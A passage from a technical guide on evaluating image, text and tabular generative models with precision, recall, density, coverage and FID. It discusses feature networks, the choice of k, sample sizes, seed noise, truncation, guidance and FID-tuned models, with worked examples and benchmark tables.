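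Alternatively, the ball calculation may be at fault rather than the network. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reports correlations above 0.8 between its two modified scores and the 2023 error rates, on every dataset except FFHQ. All of these newer comparisons reuse the 2023 responses, so they can't show how well the scores rank the much more realistic models of 2026.

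*RA-ClipScore* (2026) collected new human judgements of diversity by showing participants two sets of images and asking which better matched the diversity of a reference set. Recall correlated at only 0.29 with their choices, below precision at 0.39 and FID at 0.50. Density, which is meant to measure fidelity, reached 0.70. One other score had a correlation of exactly 1.0, which suggests that the test had few comparisons, so the order of the scores may not be reliable. Still, the results don't support the idea that recall matches what people mean by variety.

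### Networks with random weights

ImageNet features may be unsuitable for data that look nothing like photographs. Naeem and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits from MNIST and with spectrograms of people saying the digits zero to nine. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. They compared the 4,096 features of a trained VGG-16 with 64 features from an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. A random network still combines neighbouring pixels into larger patterns, but its features are not tuned to dogs or any other ImageNet class.

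| Generated data | Score | Trained VGG-16 | Random VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Density | 0.047 | 0.491 |
| Spoken digits | Recall | 0.029 | 0.572 |
| Spoken digits | Coverage | 0.020 | 0.653 |

Coverage is the share of balls around real samples that contain at least one generated sample. The generated digits looked good, and the generated sounds were poor but included many different digits. Naeem and colleagues therefore consider the trained network's values far too low. On StyleGAN faces, random and trained features gave the same trends as the truncation varied.

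Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. A network that gave nearly the same vector for every input would also bring the real and generated samples together. The two sets of feature vectors also differ in length, so these figures alone don't show that the lack of training caused the difference in scores. Nobody collected ratings of the digits or sounds, and "more sensible" means closer to what the experimenters saw and heard.

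### Text

For text, a language model replaces the image network and turns each sentence or document into a vector, called an embedding. In 2024, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues adapted the ball-based scores this way to evaluate language models on open-ended writing.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* replaces the yes-or-no test with distances. Let a be the average distance from an evaluated text to its nearest reference text. Let w be the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the evaluated texts to reproduce the reference distribution. Let κ be the average distance between two random reference texts. Then

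fidelity = exp(−a/κ)

diversity = exp(−(w − a)/κ)

Fidelity and diversity both equal 1 for a perfect match. Fidelity falls when generated texts lie far from anything in the reference set. Diversity falls when they lie close to reference texts but in the wrong proportions, because they must move farther to match the reference proportions than to reach their nearest neighbours.

Suppose the cats and dogs of the earlier example are topics of texts, split 50/50 in the reference set and 90/10 in the evaluated set. If all texts on a topic map to the same point and the two points are one unit apart, κ is 0.5 and a is 0. Matching the reference split requires moving 40% of the texts from cats to dogs, so w is 0.4. Fidelity is then 1 and diversity is exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45, while support precision and recall are still both 1.

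In practice, the difference is smaller. The paper compares the two pairs of scores on five collections of Wikipedia text, each with ten topics, adding the topics to the evaluated set one at a time. The two pairs gave similar results with embeddings from both E5-small (a small text-embedding model) and GPT-2. Although the theoretical definition does not depend on proportions, the nearest-neighbour estimate changed with them.

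The reference set needs particular care with text, because embeddings also pick up style. The same paper used GPT-4.1 to make variants of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each variant contained rewrites of 0.1% to 10% of the original problems, with more rewrites per problem when there were fewer originals, so that all the variants were similar in size. Scoring them against the original problems would have mixed differences in wording with differences in mathematical structure, so the experimenters built the reference set from rewrites too, one for each original. Over the seven variants, their diversity score correlated at 0.973 with the test accuracy of a small Llama model fine-tuned on each. That result supports their diversity score rather than recall, and it concerns usefulness for training. Neither pair of scores measures whether a text is true or a solution correct.

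### Tables

A row of a table is already a list of values, but the distance between two rows depends on arbitrary choices. If age is in years and income is in dollars, a difference of 50 years counts for less than a difference of 60 dollars. Categories such as blood type have no distances between them until someone assigns them numbers.

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025), a critique of fidelity and diversity scores, scales each numerical column in both the real and generated data by subtracting the real data's mean and dividing by the real data's standard deviation. It replaces each categorical column with one column per category, which holds 1 if the row belongs to that category and 0 otherwise (one-hot encoding). The units and the order of the categories then have no effect on the scores. The encoding still affects how much each column counts, because two rows that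 differ only in one category are √2 apart, the same distance as two rows that differ only by about 1.4 standard deviations in one numerical column.

Scaling is essential for these scores. When Räisä and colleagues stretched one column that had the same distribution in both sets, precision and recall changed enough to fail the test, while density and coverage passed. Precision and recall did pass a basic test with a heavy-tailed column (one with a few enormous values, as incomes often have). Both scores still fell as the two sets moved apart in another column.

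Standardising doesn't help when a generator gets only one of many columns wrong. Suppose a table has 100 independent standardised columns. Two rows are typically about √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, and an error of three standard deviations in one column raises this only to √209 ≈ 14.5. All six pairs of scores that Räisä and colleagues tested failed a check of this kind. All six also failed to reliably distinguish whole numbers from continuous values, although most of those failures occurred only when the rounding was very fine. Someone evaluating a table should therefore also compare the columns one at a time.

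A neural network trained on the real table can give more weight to the columns that matter. The only pair of scores that came close to passing the 100-column kind of test used such a network. But how the network is designed and trained can also change the scores.

### How to choose

For ordinary photographs, DINOv2 has the best supporting evidence, though most of that evidence is for the Fréchet distance. Recent papers such as *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) and *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) add a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, but still take precision and recall from an older standard tool that uses Inception-v3. Anyone who wants to compare with published precision and recall has to use the same tool. Computing both scores again with DINOv2 takes little time, and if the two networks rank the models differently, neither ranking can be trusted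 without looking at the images. Stein and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on an old graphics card to process 50,000 images with the ViT-L/14 version. The smaller ViT-B/14 took 4 minutes and gave similar results, so they suggest it for tracking a model during development.

The network should also be independent of the generator. Some new models work inside a space built on DINOv2 features, which may give them an advantage when they are scored with DINOv2. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) includes one such image generator, SeFi-Image. The paper's own method had the best DINOv2 score in all nine settings. With CLIP features, two other methods beat it on SeFi-Image in one setting, and the paper treats CLIP as the more independent measure for that generator.

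A specialised network isn't always better for medical images. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) cites a study in which a network trained on radiology images matched human judgements of realism less well than one trained on ImageNet. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 as its main feature space. It also replaces the balls with plain distances, measuring realism as a synthetic image's distance to the third-nearest real image and diversity as its distance to the third-nearest other synthetic image. This diversity measure doesn't use real data, so strange images can raise it.

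For an unfamiliar kind of data, such as spectrograms or microscope images, the evaluator can test candidate networks before scoring any model. They can split the real data in two and score one half against the other to see what values a perfect model would get. They can then damage one half to check whether the features reflect the faults that matter. Blurring or distorting the samples should lower precision, and removing whole categories should lower recall. The candidates should include a network with random weights and, if one exists, a network specialised for that kind of data.

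Scores from different networks aren't comparable, and the same network can give different values if the images are prepared differently. Stein and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for a StyleGAN2 face model, instead of the published 4.30, only because they had shrunk the real photographs with a different resizing filter. Papers should report the network, its version, the layer and the resizing method with each score.

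## Choosing k, the sample sizes and the reference set

A precision of 0.78 is hard to interpret without knowing the evaluator's settings, which can move the score across much of the range from 0 to 1. Vashist and colleagues showed this by changing only k. They generated 10,000 images with iMF-XL/2, an ImageNet model that produces each image in one step, and scored them against 10,000 real photographs using Inception-v3 features.

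| k | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Increasing k never lowers either score, because each ball grows or stays the same size. Points already inside a ball stay inside, and some that were outside now fall in. At the largest possible k, each ball reaches the farthest sample in its own set, and nearly every point falls inside a ball. In the table, both scores are so close to 1 by k = 20 that they barely distinguish a good model from a better one.

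No theory determines the right k, and Naeem and colleagues could find no exact principle behind the original choice of k = 3 with 50,000 samples. The main reason to keep k = 3 is to allow comparison with earlier results. Scoring at a second value, such as 5, adds almost no computation because the distances are the same. If two models change order between the two values, the difference between them is too small to matter. For example, when Vashist and colleagues scored 32 models and sampling settings with DINOv2, going from k = 1 to k = 3 mostly preserved the order, but BigGAN's precision went from just above that of a newer model, Drifting-B (0.12 against 0.11), to just below it (0.29 against 0.30).

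### What a perfect model would score

A perfect model does not score 1 on precision or recall. Naeem and colleagues drew both the "real" and "generated" samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, so the model was perfect, and measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. Vashist and colleagues scored 10,000 real ImageNet images against 10,000 other real ones. At k = 1, precision was 0.51 and recall was 0.52.

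This happens because the balls leave gaps. Suppose we draw a new sample from the same distribution as the N real ones. If we sort it and N − 1 of the real samples by distance from the remaining one, the new sample is equally likely to have any of the N ranks. It lies inside the remaining sample's ball if it is among the k nearest, which has probability k/N. A new sample therefore lies in k of the N balls on average. But some new samples land in a crowded spot and lie in many balls, while others lie in none, and precision only counts whether a sample lies in at least one.

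A formula for a perfect model's precision would have to account for how much the balls overlap. If each ball contained a new sample independently of the others, the chance that all N balls miss it would be (1 − k/N)^N, or about e^(−k). A perfect model would then have a precision of 0.63 at k = 1 and 0.95 at k = 3. Real ImageNet photographs scored only 0.51 and 0.76, so their balls overlap more than independent ones would. For samples on a line, the balls overlap less than independent ones would. With k = 1 and many samples, a quarter of new samples lie in no ball, half lie in one and a quarter lie in two, so a perfect model has a precision of 0.75.

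Naeem and colleagues say that precision and recall have no simple expression because of this dependence between balls, although they derive one for coverage. They also found that, with the same k and sample sizes, identical distributions scored very differently on Gaussian data and on VGG-16 features of faces, so a value from someone else's data doesn't show what score to expect on your own.

To find the score a perfect model would get, evaluators have to score real data against real data. They need a second set of real samples that doesn't overlap with the reference set and is the same size as the generated set. They score this second set as if a model had produced it, using the same code, features and k. Repeating this with several random splits shows how much the score varies.

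This baseline changes how to interpret the scores of iMF-XL/2. At k = 1, the model's precision of 0.52 is about the same as the 0.51 of real photographs, but its recall is 0.44, compared with 0.52 for photographs. Without the baseline, the model's scores would suggest that it fails about half the time on both counts. A larger k can hide the difference in recall. At k = 3, the model scores 0.70 and photographs score 0.71, although the photographs' score comes from a larger set of 50,000.

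A model can score higher precision than real data. If it avoids unusual images, most of its samples land where the balls around many real images overlap, so a larger share of them fall inside at least one ball than real photographs would. Precision well above the real-data score is therefore more likely to mean that the model has lost variety than that its images look better than real ones.

### How many real and generated samples

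For precision, the balls are centered only on real samples, so generating more images makes the score less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. When Vashist and colleagues used 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real photographs in place of generated images, precision was 0.51 each time.

Adding real samples makes the balls smaller but more numerous. For a perfect model, these effects roughly cancel, since a generated sample still lies in k balls on average. But a flawed model's bad images lie some distance from the real ones, so the smaller balls may no longer contain them. A larger reference set therefore tends to make precision a stricter test.

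Recall draws its balls around the generated images, so a small generated set has large balls and can give a poor model a high score. This happened with the radiology images, whose recall rose after evaluators deleted most of them. When real photographs served as the generated set, recall hardly changed with the size of the set. It was 0.52 with 10,000 images, 0.49 with 30,000 and 0.50 with 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider this a defect, arguing that a denser set gives each reference image a closer match, so a measure of diversity should improve. That is fair if the score is meant to describe a particular collection of images. But someone comparing models wants to measure a property of the model, which would be harder if the score rose whenever a developer generated more images.

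The usual ImageNet reference set of 10,000 real images has only about ten per class, so many balls probably extend into other classes. FID often uses a much larger reference set. Vashist and colleagues used all 1.2 million training images for theirs, so FID and precision in the same row of a results table may be based on different sets of real images.

With 10,000 reference images and 50,000 generated images, precision and recall are on slightly different scales, so a perfect model would seem slightly better at fidelity than at diversity. In the earlier test on missing classes, real photographs from all 1,000 classes had a precision of 0.757 but a recall of 0.711. If both sets had been the same size, the two expected values would have been equal, because nothing would distinguish one random set of photographs from the other. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from the unequal sizes.

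The reference set should be a random sample of the data the model is meant to reproduce, with the same mix of classes and the same cropping and resizing. A comparison between models should use the same reference images for all of them. The choice between training and held-out images also matters, because a model may have copied its training images.

### Noise from random seeds

Scores also change from run to run when every setting is fixed. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured this variation in *The FID Lottery*. They trained SiT-B/2, an ImageNet model that turns noise into an image over many steps, 25 times with the same recipe. They changed only the random seed, which determined the initial weights, the order of the training images and the noise added during training. They generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each model, using a new sampling seed for each set, and scored all 250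 sets against the same 50,000 training photographs using Inception-v3 features.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation between sets from one model | Standard deviation between the 25 models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 0.137 | 0.438 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.0044 | 0.0012 |

Retraining the model changed FID about three times as much as generating new images did. For precision, the two effects were about equal. The recall figures show variation from generating new images but no effect of retraining. Each model's average comes from ten sets of images, so sampling alone should make the averages vary by about 0.0044/√10 ≈ 0.0014, more than the observed 0.0012.

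Recall is noisier than precision because its balls change with every new set of generated images. The balls for precision are built around the real photographs, which stay the same, so a new set only supplies 50,000 new points to test. If the tests are independent, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of points. This gives 0.0022 for precision, and the observed value was 1.27 times as large. For recall, when one ball moves or shrinks, all the real photographs near its edge can change from covered to uncovered together. The observed standard deviation was 2.11 times the value for independent tests, about what one would expect from testing only 11,000 photographs independently.

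Judging by these figures, when two methods have each been trained and sampled once, a difference of less than about 0.012 in either precision or recall could be due to chance at the 95% level. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* lists a recall of 0.601 for Drifting-B and 0.602 for the larger Drifting-L, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The threshold may be too low for other models. Dufour and colleagues also followed four sizes of SiT through longer training. For the two middle sizes, the spread in recall between retrained models was typically about 1.4% of the recall value, compared with 0.4% in the main experiment, and it did not shrink as training continued. Seeds' recall rankings at earlier checkpoints also poorly predicted their final ranking, so early recall is not a good way to choose which run to continue. All of these models had the same basic design and training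 data.

Estimates from small datasets can be even noisier. Vashist and Li (2026), in *ROMS-IMLE*, trained image generators on about 1,000 photographs of flowers and ran each experiment with three seeds. Three versions of their training objective had recalls of 0.74 ± 0.01, 0.72 ± 0.02 and 0.73 ± 0.02 (± standard deviation). These recalls are too close to distinguish the versions, although their FIDs, which ranged from 13.90 to 19.80, were clearly different.

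Averaging over several generated sets reduces the noise in recall with little extra compute. For precision, it removes only part of the noise, and reducing the rest requires training the model more than once.

A developer's sampling settings can affect precision and recall far more than the seed does. Dufour and colleagues generated the images for the main experiment without guidance, then searched for the guidance strength that gave the lowest FID for each model and sampling seed. With this guidance, mean precision rose from 0.485 to 0.843, and mean recall fell from 0.314 to 0.135. The change in precision was more than a hundred times its standard deviation between seeds.

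### One model with two very different scores

Priming-L, the larger model in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, has a precision of 0.781 in its own paper and 0.20 in the comparison by Vashist and colleagues. The original score comes from 50,000 generated images, and the appendix that reports it doesn't specify k, the feature network or the reference set. Vashist and colleagues compared 100,000 generated images with 100,000 random training photographs. They used features from the largest DINOv2 model, scaled every feature vector to length 1 and set k = 1, then repeated the calculation with k = 3.

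| Model | Precision, Priming paper | Precision, DINOv2, k = 1 | Precision, DINOv2, k = 3 | Recall, Priming paper | Recall, DINOv2, k = 1 | Recall, DINOv2, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 0.815 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.602 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Priming-L | 0.781 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.649 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| JiT-H | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Raising k from 1 to 3 closes less than half of the gap in Priming-L's precision. The rest probably comes from the feature network and the size of the reference set, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributes. The two papers may also have scored different checkpoints, since the Priming paper describes several versions of the model. That would explain little of the gap, because every version of Priming-L in that paper has a precision of 0.77 or 0.78.

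The order of the models also changes, so multiplying one paper's scores by a constant can't correct for the difference. Drifting-L has the highest precision of the three in the Priming paper and the lowest with DINOv2, at either k.

Even scaling the vectors can affect a comparison. With k = 3 and unscaled DINOv2 vectors, BigGAN and Priming-L both have a precision of 0.46. After scaling, BigGAN's precision falls to 0.29 and Priming-L's to 0.45.

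The highest precision among the 32 entries in that comparison was 0.35, so Priming-L's 0.20 is less poor than it sounds. A reader would need the score of real photographs under the same settings to judge how far Priming-L falls short.

### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret precision and recall or to reproduce them:

- the value of k, preferably with the scores at a second value
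- the number of real samples and the number of generated samples
- where the reference set comes from, including whether it is training or held-out data, how the evaluator chose the samples and the mix of classes
- the feature network, its version and layer, the method of resizing and cropping, and any scaling of the feature vectors
- the precision and recall of separate real data under the same settings
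- the model checkpoint and its sampling settings, such as guidance, truncation and the number of steps
- how many times the developers trained the model, how many sets they generated from each trained model, and the standard deviation for each kind of repetition
- the software that computed the scores, with its version

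## Reading precision and recall together with FID

Papers on image generation usually report FID beside precision and recall, but they tend to rank models by FID. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, for example, leads with an FID of 1.19 and reports precision and recall in an appendix. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used FID to compare models overall, precision to measure fidelity, and recall to measure diversity. The three scores often rank models differently, and the pattern of these differences can help to identify a model's fault.

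### How FID works

To compute FID, evaluators run the real and generated images through Inception-v3, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. They calculate the mean and covariance of each set, then measure the Fréchet distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

μ_r and μ_g are the mean feature vectors of the real and generated images, so the first term measures how far apart the two averages are. Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariance matrices. Their diagonal entries give the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features rise and fall together. The exponent 1/2 denotes a matrix square root, which gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal entries of the matrix in brackets. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal.

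With only one feature, the formula becomes much simpler. If the means are m_r and m_g and the standard deviations are s_r and s_g, then

FID = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 4.6% of them lie more than two units from zero. Three Gaussian models with different faults get the same score:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | FID | Samples more than 2 from zero |
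|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.006% |
| Too wide | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 18% |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 7% |

The narrow model lacks variety, while the wide one produces four times as many outlying samples as it should. Both models get the same FID because FID squares the difference in spread, which removes the sign.

An FID of zero doesn't prove that two distributions are the same. Vashist and colleagues point out that a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like a standard Gaussian. The Fréchet distance between the two is therefore zero, although the uniform distribution has no tails. A model that produced only −1 and 1, equally often, would also score zero against the Gaussian.

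FID also depends on the number of images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million different entries, and errors in estimating them raise the score. Vashist and colleagues compared random samples of ImageNet training photographs with the whole training set. A sample of 10,000 scored 4.13, 30,000 scored 1.37 and 50,000 scored 0.85. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, so FIDs are comparable only when the sample sizes match.

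### Equal FID with good and broken faces

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues picked four StyleGAN setups, with different amounts of truncation and training, to show what FID can hide. The older clustering method had failed on these same setups.

| Setup | Generated faces | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good but very similar | High | Low | Poor |
| B | Slightly worse, more varied | Somewhat lower | Higher | About the same as D |
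| C | More varied still, some distorted | Lower | Higher still | Clearly the best |
| D | Varied, nearly all of low quality | Much lower | About the same as C | About the same as B |

FID alone would give a developer no reason to prefer B to D, even though almost every image from D is broken. Precision makes the difference immediately clear. The researchers could not think of an application that would favour D.

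The poor FID of setup A suggests that FID weighted variety more than image quality here. The choice of network may contribute, since Inception-v3 responds mostly to things outside the face. But it can't be the whole explanation, because precision detected the broken faces using VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. The researchers chose these setups as illustrations and judged the faces by eye, so the experiment shows that FID can miss a serious fault but not how often it does.

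### Good FID with most of the variety missing

FID can also miss a lack of variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored BigGAN separately on several ImageNet classes, using all the real images in each class (around 1,300) and the same number of generated ones. For "Lemon" and "Broccoli", recall was very low but FID was quite good.

FID measures spread in absolute units, so the same proportional loss of diversity raises it less in a class whose images are similar. Suppose that, on a single feature, the real images of one class have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the generated ones 0.1. Losing half the spread adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to FID. In a more varied class, where the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the same proportional loss adds 1² = 1, a hundred times as much. Recall is the same in both cases, because the nearest-neighbour balls used to compute it scale with the data. Photographs of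 lemons resemble one another, so a model can miss most of their differences with little increase in FID.

Many of the classes that BigGAN's developers had called difficult contain human faces or objects with a precise structure. The difficult classes had clearly lower precision than the easy ones but higher recall, and on inspection BigGAN had captured much of the variation within them. Dogs and cats had high precision and fairly high recall, probably because ImageNet has so many classes of them and therefore so many training images.

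The FIDs for single classes are rough because 1,300 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. The estimation error also grows with the variation in a class, which makes varied classes look worse. So FID is a poor guide to which classes a model has learned well, even when it ranks models sensibly on the full data set.

### Truncation and the Pareto frontier

A developer can trade recall for precision in a trained model by truncating its input, so a single pair of scores describes only one setting of the model. If one model has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.40, and another has 0.70 and 0.55, neither is better on both. With less truncation, the first might reach 0.70 and 0.60, which would match the second's precision and exceed its recall.

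Evaluators can score each model at many settings and compare the models' Pareto frontiers. A setting is on the frontier if no other setting scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. Suppose three settings have precision and recall of (0.74, 0.40), (0.70, 0.46) and (0.71, 0.39). The third is off the frontier because the first beats it on both scores. The other two are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on the application. If one model's frontier lies above another's at every level of recall, that model is better whatever trade-off the user wants.

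Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used frontiers to compare versions of StyleGAN, each saved at many points during training. Single snapshots would have been unreliable, since FID could vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive ones. Several design choices turned out to move the model along the trade-off:

- Removing a layer that shows the discriminator (the classifier the GAN tries to fool) how varied a batch of images is raised precision and lowered recall.
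- Weakening a penalty on the discriminator by a factor of 100 had the same effect, only stronger.
- Shifting the discriminator's input images at random improved precision at the cost of recall.
- Turning off a normalization step in the generator improved recall.

Only one of the changes tested, switching off progressive growing, made both precision and recall worse. Progressive growing starts training with small images and gradually increases their size. The versions with the best FIDs had high recall, and the one with the highest recall set a new FID record for that data set. A developer who selected by FID alone would have chosen variety over fidelity without noticing the trade-off.

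When frontiers are compared, each method should contribute the same number of snapshots, because the best of fifty noisy snapshots will usually look better than the best of five. Evaluators should also generate new images from the settings on the frontier and score them again, because some settings are there by luck.

#### When truncation raises precision without better images

Precision is an average over all generated samples, so a developer can raise it by having the model repeat an image that counts as realistic. Suppose a model has a precision of 0.70 and its average face counts as realistic. If the developer replaces a random half of its output with that face, precision rises to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, even though the other images are unchanged.

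Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this method alongside more sensible ones. StyleGAN first converts its random input into an intermediate vector, and most of the methods act on that vector:

| Method | Treatment of the vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Discard unlikely vectors and draw again | Worse than clamping |
| Clamping | Move unlikely vectors to the edge of the likely region | Best by FID and by eye |
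| Interpolation | Pull every vector towards the average | Competitive on precision and recall, much worse when FID replaces recall |
| Random replacement | Replace a random subset with the average | Same problem, in its most extreme form |

Interpolation, the usual StyleGAN truncation method, uses the factor ψ to move every vector closer to the average, including those that already gave good images, which inflates precision. Clamping changes only the outliers. Random replacement even raised recall slightly, for the same reason that deleting images did in the radiology test.

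FID detects both methods because it depends on how often a model produces each kind of image. If a model produces the average face half the time, its images have a much smaller covariance than the real data, however wide their support. FID is therefore the score to check when a new sampling method improves precision without an apparent drop in recall.

### Guidance in diffusion models

Early diffusion models had no working equivalent of truncation. Reducing the random noise during generation only made the images blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs outperformed diffusion models partly because GAN developers could trade diversity for fidelity, and they introduced classifier guidance to make the same trade possible with diffusion models. At each denoising step, a classifier calculates which small change would make the image more recognizable as the requested class, and the sampler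 adds some of that change.

The effect is roughly to multiply the probability of an image x in class c by a power of the classifier's confidence:

guided probability ∝ p(x | c) × p(c | x)^w

The guidance strength w is 0 for an unguided model. Suppose 80% of the photographs in a class show the whole animal, and the classifier gives them a confidence of 0.9. The other 20% show the animal half hidden and get a confidence of 0.3. At w = 1, the half-hidden animals fall to about 8% of the output, and at w = 4 to 0.3%. The output becomes more typical, which raises precision, and the unusual images nearly disappear, which lowers recall.

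Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worried that a classifier-guided model might get a good FID merely by exploiting the weaknesses of image classifiers, since FID relies on one. They removed the classifier and trained one network to predict the noise in an image z both with and without the class label. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction(z, c) − w × prediction(z)

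Subtracting the unlabelled prediction exaggerates what is specific to the class. This produced a similar trade-off between quality and diversity, so an attack on the classifier is not needed to explain the gains.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) lists precision and recall on ImageNet at increasing strengths of classifier guidance. It compares an ordinary classifier with a robust one, which resists small, deliberately misleading changes to the image.

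| Guidance strength | Precision, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Precision, robust | Recall, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Each pair of columns shows how precision and recall trade off as the strength changes. The robust classifier equals or beats the ordinary one on both scores at every strength, so it gives a better trade-off, though only the gaps at strengths 1 and 4 are clearly larger than the expected noise. FID was best at a strength of 0.5 with the ordinary classifier and 1 with the robust one. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) describes the same pattern for a newer method, with FID improving up to some strength and then getting worse.

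The guidance strength with the best FID does not always preserve variety. In the table, it lowers the ordinary model's recall by only 0.06, but in the seed experiment of Dufour and colleagues, choosing guidance by FID more than halved recall. Their unguided model was much weaker, so better images probably made up for a large loss of variety.

Not every Fréchet distance favours variety over quality the way FID did with the StyleGAN faces. Stein and colleagues compared images from DiT-XL/2 at guidance scales of 1.5 and 4. At 4, the images fooled people more often but were less varied within each class. Their Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features was worse than at 1.5 but still very good, so Stein and colleagues concluded that the DINOv2 version emphasizes fidelity more than diversity.

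Newer guidance methods need the same comparison of frontiers. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) plots precision and recall over a range of guidance strengths, and its method covers about as wide a range of recall as classifier-free guidance, with better precision. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) tested twelve combinations of model and existing guidance method and reports a lower FID in all of them. In one, recall rose from 0.520 to 0.612 while precision fell. We can't tell from those two points alone whether the method improved the frontier or only moved the model along it, since weaker guidance would also have raised recall.

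### Models tuned directly on FID

Until recently, developers improved FID only indirectly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses it directly as a training target. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step handles only about a thousand, so they kept running averages of the mean and covariance over recent batches, calculated FID from those, and adjusted the generator using only the current batch.

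The researchers' best models reached an FID of 0.72 with 50,000 images. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the models had not trained on, scored 1.68. By FID, the generated images were closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were. Yet people who compared images in pairs preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator tested. Among versions of one small model, the one tuned on Inception-v3 features had the lowest FID, at 0.81. Versions tuned on the features of DINOv2 and two other recent networks had FIDs between 4.89 and 7.71, but the researchers judged that these versions produced better-formed objects.

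Vashist and colleagues included these models in their November 2026 benchmark and measured an FID of 0.39 for two models tuned on Inception-v3 features. Much of the drop from 0.72 probably comes from using 100,000 images instead of 50,000. Judging by the trend in smaller samples, a random sample of 100,000 training photographs would itself score about 0.4, so FID can register almost no further improvement.

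The next table gives some of their results. FID uses Inception-v3, while the other scores use DINOv2, with k = 1 for precision and recall. FD is the Fréchet distance.

| Model | FID | FD, DINOv2 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 129 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| JiT-H | 1.65 | 80 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
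| RAR-XL | 1.19 | 263 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 1.03 | 76 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| JiT-H tuned on FID | 0.39 | 124 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| pMF-H tuned on FID | 0.39 | 68 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, but DiT-XL/2 has three times the precision and twice the recall. StyleGAN-XL was the least convincing ImageNet model in the 2023 human study, which supports this difference. RAR-XL and SiT-XL/2 with REPA differ almost as much. The two models that share an FID of 0.39 differ widely on every other score.

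Tuning a model on FID can raise or lower its precision and recall, so a record FID doesn't show whether either has improved. For JiT-H, tuning cut FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but lowered both precision and recall. It also turned JiT-H from a model that needs many steps into one that needs a single step, which may explain part of the loss. For pMF-H, which already worked in one step, tuning raised precision from 0.24 to 0.26 and recall from 0.35 to 0.42.

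Most of these disagreements come from the change of network, since the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features also disagrees with FID. Isolating what precision and recall add requires comparing scores from the same network. IMM with 8 steps and the tuned JiT-H have similar DINOv2 distances (129 and 124) and similar precision, but IMM's recall is 0.44 and JiT-H's is 0.33. Here recall points to a difference in variety that the Fréchet distance doesn't show.

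### Rankings that look wrong

The benchmark also contains results that count against precision and recall. IMM is a model that can generate an image in one step or a few, and more steps should improve its output:

| IMM steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.11 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.69 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

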